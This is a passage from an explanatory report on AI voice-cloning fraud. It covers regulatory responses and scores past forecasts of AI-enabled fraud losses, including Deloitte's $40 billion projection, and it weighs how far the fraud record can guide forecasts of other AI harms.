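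| Singapore | The customer | The customer |
| United States | The customer | Usually the customer |

In none of these places do the rules on bank transfers help a victim who handed over cash.

### Rules for callers and toolmakers

Other rules are meant to deter the people who make the calls. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that existing limits on "artificial or prerecorded" voices in phone calls cover AI-generated voices, so callers generally need the recipient's consent before using one. The ruling makes it easier to act against companies that make automated calls in bulk. It adds little against scammers who fake distress calls, since they are already committing fraud, and it may not cover a criminal who speaks live through voice-conversion software.

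The fake Biden calls show that enforcement has limits even when investigators find the person responsible. The FCC based its fine on a separate law against faking caller ID, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of the criminal charges in June 2025.

The FTC's impersonation rule, in effect since April 2024, bans posing as a business or a government body and lets the agency ask a court to fine violators and order refunds for victims. The FTC brought five cases in the first year, including some against companies that claimed government links while selling help with student loans. That is very few compared with the more than 1 million imposter scams people reported to the agency in 2025. Callers in other countries can also ignore an American court's orders.

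The rule also doesn't cover someone who poses as a private person, such as a victim's grandson. In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending the rule to these cases and making companies liable if they supply a tool that they know, or have reason to know, customers will use for illegal impersonation. A year later, it had not adopted either change. The liability change could have given voice-cloning services a reason to verify consent instead of just asking users to tick a box.

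Some laws impose duties on companies that make voice-cloning tools. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 lets people sue a company whose tool has the main purpose of copying voices without permission. A general cloning service can argue that this doesn't describe its tool, because most of its customers make audiobooks or adverts. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer speech-generation systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it as generated, but it doesn't require them to check that the speaker agreed to be cloned.

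Making cloning services pay for fraud would fit the principle of charging whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply, because a consent check costs little. But victims would first have to show which service made the voice, usually without a recording, and criminals could switch to free models.

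## Using this record to forecast harm from later AI capabilities

Refund rules and payment controls take years to introduce, so governments and banks often must choose them before they know how much harm a new technology will do. Cloned-voice fraud offers a test of forecasts of such harm, because researchers warned of it several years before the tools became cheap.

### What the early forecasts got right

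In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expected criminals to impersonate people with synthetic speech. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They wrote that most people can't mimic someone else's voice realistically, and saw "no obvious reason" why synthetic speech couldn't become indistinguishable from a genuine recording.

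They also described how AI would change crime in general. More people would be able to carry out a given attack, each could attack more often, and attackers would start targeting people who had not been worth the effort before.

| Forecast in 2018 | Record so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals will impersonate people with synthetic speech | Arup confirmed a case, and New York prosecutors have charged another | Right |
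| Synthetic speech could become indistinguishable from real speech | Listeners in one test judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human | Nearly right |
| The technology is plausible within five years | Cloning became cheap around 2022 or 2023 | Right |
| Software may eventually pose as another person on a video call | Arup, January 2024 | Right, but with no date |
| More attackers, attacks and targets | Cheap tools make this likely, but nobody has counted | Open |
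| More effective attacks | No data from real calls compare clones with human impersonators | Open |
| Size of the losses | No figure to compare with the record | Not forecast |

The two open forecasts would be hard to score even with better data, because Brundage and colleagues expected these changes only if society failed to develop adequate defences. British losses to impersonation have fallen since 2021, which could mean that the forecast was wrong or that the banks' defences worked.

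A second group of experts ranked crimes instead of describing them. *AI-enabled future crime*, published in 2020, reports on a workshop where 31 people from universities, government, the police and business compared 18 kinds of AI crime. They rated each crime's harm, its profit for the criminal, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to defeat. The organisers then calculated an overall score:

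Score = the lower of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

A crime therefore scored high only if it was both feasible and damaging. Audio and video impersonation ranked highest. The participants foresaw criminals posing as elderly people's children to get money from them, although they pictured this happening over video calls.

Some of their other expectations have held up less well. They thought individuals would be the easiest targets for impersonation for money, but companies have had the largest documented losses so far. They also suspected that changes in people's behaviour might be the only effective defence, but banks have since frozen a good deal of stolen money after victims had believed the caller and paid.

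The ranking does not show how large the losses would be. Each group of participants had to spread the crimes across a fixed grid shaped like a bell curve, and the organisers rescaled the results for each dimension to the same average and spread, so impersonation could have come first whether it was going to cost £1 million or £1 billion a year.

Remembering only the forecast that came true would also give both groups too much credit. A fair score would cover their whole lists, including a cleaning robot that carries a bomb to a finance minister and small burglar robots that enter through letterboxes. The workshop did put the burglar robots in its lowest category. It looked up to 15 years ahead, so it is too early to score most of its list.

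Vaguer warnings can't be scored. Techdirt's *Get Ready for Deepfakes to be Used in Financial Scams* (2020) warned that the next big financial crime "might involve deepfakes", but it gave no size or date, so no outcome could have proved it wrong.

### Deloitte's $40 billion

In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023.

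Deloitte scored each of the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's data for its risk from generative AI. It then assumed growth rates for the different types in conservative, base and aggressive scenarios, drawing on past trends and its own specialists' opinions. Its note on the method includes neither the scores nor the growth rates, so outsiders can't rerun the calculation. Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* puts the conservative scenario at about $22 billion. Deloitte writes "as much as US$40 billion" at one point, which suggests the headline figure comes from the aggressive scenario.

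Deloitte's growth rate of 32% a year doesn't quite fit the other numbers. It would turn $12.3 billion into $37.3 billion by 2027. Reaching $40 billion would take 34%.

Deloitte's starting figure of $12.3 billion for 2023 is a bigger problem. Victims reported $12.5 billion in losses to the FBI that year from all internet crime. If Deloitte's figure covered only AI-enabled losses, generative AI would have played a part in 98% of the money lost. Deloitte more likely started from nearly all the losses in the FBI's report, whether or not AI was involved. It couldn't have taken an AI share from the FBI's data, because the bureau didn't record mentions of AI in 2023 or 2024.

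Whether the forecast has done well so far depends on what one thinks it measured. At a steady growth rate, the path to $40 billion passes through this point in 2025:

$12.3 billion × (40 ÷ 12.3)^(2/4) ≈ $22.2 billion

| What the forecast measured | Forecast path for 2025 | Recorded in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses reported to the FBI | $22.2 billion | $20.9 billion | 6% too high |
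| Losses in complaints that mention AI | $22.2 billion | $0.9 billion | 25 times too high |
| Losses that would not have occurred without generative AI | No figure | Unknown | Can't be scored |

The gap in the second row can't be due to victims failing to notice that criminals used AI. The forecast is higher than the total for all internet crime, so it would have been too high even if every criminal had used AI.

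The close match in the first row is weak evidence that Deloitte understood the effect of AI, because simply extending earlier growth would have predicted losses about as well. Total losses reported to the FBI rose by 21% in 2023 and by an average of 44% a year between 2020 and 2023. At those rates, losses in 2025 would have been $18.4 billion or $25.9 billion, and the actual total was between the two.

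The forecast looks less accurate for the type of fraud that Deloitte discussed in most detail. In its aggressive scenario, losses to email fraud involving generative AI reach about $11.5 billion in 2027. If Deloitte started from the $2.9 billion that firms and individuals lost to business email compromise in 2023, the scenario implies losses of $5.8 billion in 2025. Actual losses that year were $3.0 billion, of which complaints that mention AI accounted for $30 million.

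Total losses would have to grow by 38% a year to reach $40 billion in 2027. They grew by 26% in 2025, and two more years at that rate would bring them to $33 billion. If they reach $40 billion, many people will probably treat the forecast as proof of how much is lost because of AI, although the total would also include losses from fraud committed without AI.

A later forecast from Deloitte shows how much the choice of data affects the result. Deloitte used the FTC's complaints instead of the FBI's and counted only the 20 of 48 fraud types it considered most vulnerable to authorised payment fraud. In the baseline scenario, losses rise from an estimated $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, growing 16% a year, about half the rate in the earlier forecast.

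### A forecasting chain

A forecast is easier to check if it breaks the loss into steps:

Loss = attempts × share of people reached × share who agree to pay × average payment × (1 − share stopped or recovered)

The table applies this to distress calls in an imaginary country, using invented numbers. The first row is the starting point, each of the next five rows changes one link, and the last row changes all of them.

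| Scenario | Calls | Reached | Agree to pay | Average payment | Stopped or recovered | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 20% | 0.5% | $10,000 | 40% | $6 million |
| Clones become more convincing | 1 million | 20% | 0.75% | $10,000 | 40% | $9 million |
| AI agents make more calls | 10 million | 20% | 0.5% | $10,000 | 40% | $60 million |
| Phone networks block more calls | 1 million | 10% | 0.5% | $10,000 | 40% | $3 million |
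| Callers turn to poorer victims | 1 million | 20% | 0.5% | $3,000 | 40% | $1.8 million |
| Banks stop more payments | 1 million | 20% | 0.5% | $10,000 | 70% | $3 million |
| AI agents make more calls and every other link changes too | 10 million | 10% | 0.2% | $3,000 | 50% | $3 million |

An AI agent here is software that runs the whole call, from dialing and speaking in the cloned voice to answering questions and explaining how to pay. Criminals have usually had to choose between a crude approach to many people and a careful approach to a few. Brundage and colleagues foresaw that automation could make that choice less necessary.

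Losses in the two rows with AI agents differ twentyfold, although the number of calls is the same. In the last row, people who get such calls every week have become suspicious, and the agents have moved on to victims with less money. Twice as many people agree to pay as at the starting point, but the country loses half as much. A laboratory test of the agent's voice would provide only part of the evidence for one link, the share of people who agree to pay.

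BioCatch's count of British scam attempts grew much faster in 2025 than the number of successful frauds. This gives some reason to expect the share of attempts that succeed to change. A forecast that multiplied losses by the growth in attempts would have been far too high.

The chain also holds only if criminals can collect from everyone who agrees to pay. The Dominican ring needed runners to pick up packages of cash. Suppose a similar ring can collect 1,500 packages a year. Ten times as many calls would persuade 10,000 people instead of 1,000, but the ring could take money from only 1,500 of them. At $10,000 each, with 40% stopped or recovered, the loss would be $9 million instead of $60 million. Forecasting the effect of AI agents on this kind of fraud therefore requires knowing how many runners and bank accounts criminals have, as well as what speech software can do.

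If each of the five links in the chain could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the resulting forecast could be wrong by a factor of about 4.7 (2 to the power of √5). A central forecast of $6 million would then range from about $1.3 million to $28 million. Added loss is even more uncertain, because estimating it requires a second chain for the same year without the new capability.

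### Whether the lessons apply to other harms

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose judging AI models that anyone can download by their marginal risk. This is the risk they add to what people can already do with other tools, so added loss is much the same idea in money. Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
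2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without the models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the models add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They used these steps to check seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One of the seven, a 2019 study that covered voice cloning, clearly identified financial scams as a threat but contained little about the harm they were already doing or how well existing defences worked. It also barely compared the risk with that from other technologies. Complaint data and bank records have since partly filled the first two gaps, but the comparison is still missing.

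Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences. Lessons from fraud may not apply to these images, because a criminal who deceives someone with a cloned voice still has to get the money past a bank or a courier, while a fake sexual image does harm as soon as other people see it.

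With this approach, a comparison made when a model is released may soon be out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that users can retrain a downloadable model in ways that weaken its safeguards. It recommends deciding in advance which events should trigger a new comparison. It also finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

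In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades because firms and institutions adapt slowly. Electricity, for example, took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity statistics, and factories had to change their layouts first.

Criminals may adopt new AI capabilities faster than organisations do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case against alarm about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how well society prepares. They want most defences to be downstream of the AI model, such as using email filters and safer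 browsers against phishing rather than a model that refuses to write persuasive emails.

In the record on cloned voices, the evidence for payment controls is stronger than the evidence for consent checks at cloning services. The evidence on how quickly criminals adopted cloning is harder to interpret. Only 2.2% of complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI, years after cloning became cheap. Criminals may have been slow to adopt it because human callers were already good enough, or victims may not have noticed its use.

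The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of the economic argument but disagrees about the risks. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he thinks AI develops abilities even its makers don't foresee, and that this can justify governments in keeping dangerous products off the market. The record on cloned voices can't settle this disagreement, because experts foresaw that fraud. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their six steps don't cover risks nobody has thought of.

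Both sides have to consider how little time there may be to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most advanced AI models and widely available ones at a few months at most. They conclude that if restrictions on models can delay access by only a few months, governments should urgently invest in defences. But name checks on bank accounts took about eight years to spread from the Netherlands to the whole euro area. Britain had its checks in place before cloning became cheap only because banks had built them to stop older frauds. Where no such general defence exists, a few months' warning would probably not be enough to build one.

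*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on a wide range of AI risks. Its evidence on fraud resembles the evidence on cloned voices. Individual cases are well established, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited, according to AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes a similar gap for political and other manipulation. AI-generated content can change people's beliefs in experiments, but there is still little evidence that it manipulates people at scale.

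The ease of attempting fraud is not enough on its own to forecast companies' losses. AI tools have made attempts easier, and the law firm Hogan Lovells concludes from the report that it is "easier than ever to defraud a corporate", but losses to business email compromise have barely risen in the FBI's data. The firm also quotes the report's finding that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of most risk management measures "remains limited".

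### Where fraud is a poor guide

Fraud happens so often that a change in its frequency soon becomes visible. If the 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025 were independent, chance alone would change such a count by only about 1% from one year to the next. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a few years without one are weak evidence that it is unlikely. Five such years rule out only an annual probability above 45%, with 95% confidence.

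A very rare event can have a higher expected cost than all the frauds in the FBI's AI figures. Suppose some misuse of AI has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. Its expected cost is $1 billion a year, slightly more than the $893 million in AI-attributed loss. Yet there is a 90% chance that a century of records would show no loss from it.

Frequent fraud also gives defenders practice. A bank that misses one fake distress call can change its checks before the next, and it may be able to freeze the money, but no comparable step would stop a pandemic. Motives differ too, because a fraudster gives up when the calls stop making money, while a terrorist may not care about the cost.

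Voice cloning gives criminals a new way to do something that many of them could already do. An AI capability could have a quite different effect where very few people already have the skill. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from around the start of 2024 in which language models gave people little more of the information needed for a biological attack than the internet did. Those studies tested much weaker models than today's. Someone planning such an attack would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, so a forecast should account for each of these separately.

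The ratings in the last column of this table are rough judgements based on these differences.

| Harm | Possible without AI | Chance to stop or undo it | Value of the fraud record as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | Yes, in bulk | Good: filters and payment controls | High |
| Attacks on software flaws | Yes, with automated tools | Fair if owners fix the flaws in time | Moderate |
| Sexual images of real people | Yes, with more effort | Poor once others have seen them | Low |
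| Biological attacks | Only for a few people | Fair before release, poor afterwards | Very low |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk has no useful reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to calculate a probability. That seems right for catastrophes, but the fraud record is a reasonable starting point for forecasting high-volume crimes that end in a payment.

### What to record before a capability spreads

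Much of the uncertainty about cloned voices comes from data that nobody collected in time. For the next capability, researchers and authorities could record the following early on:

- **The harm before the capability arrives.** Monthly counts and losses for at least two years would make a later change visible.
- **Failed attempts, and results without the tool.** Forecasters need both to see what the tool adds. Results without it get harder to measure once most criminals use the software and few human callers are left to study.
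- **The evidence that AI was involved.** Records should show who established it and how, and should list voice, text and images separately.
- **Dates and prices.** Analysts need to know when a tool first worked well in each language, what it cost, and when banks or phone companies introduced new defences.
- **What else the crime requires.** For fraud this includes lists of targets, couriers and accounts to receive the money. For a biological attack it includes materials and laboratory equipment.
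- **Near misses.** Where the harm itself is too rare to count, authorities can count warning signs, such as suspicious orders that suppliers of synthetic DNA turn away.

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend requiring companies to report harmful incidents. They point out that little is known about how criminals use AI.

Forecasters should write predictions that others can score. For example, one could predict with 80% probability that the FBI's report for 2027 will show losses to distress calls of between $4 million and $25 million. If the forecaster makes many such predictions, about eight in ten of the results should fall within the stated ranges. The ranges should also be narrower than those from simply extending past growth, because otherwise the forecaster's knowledge of AI has added nothing.
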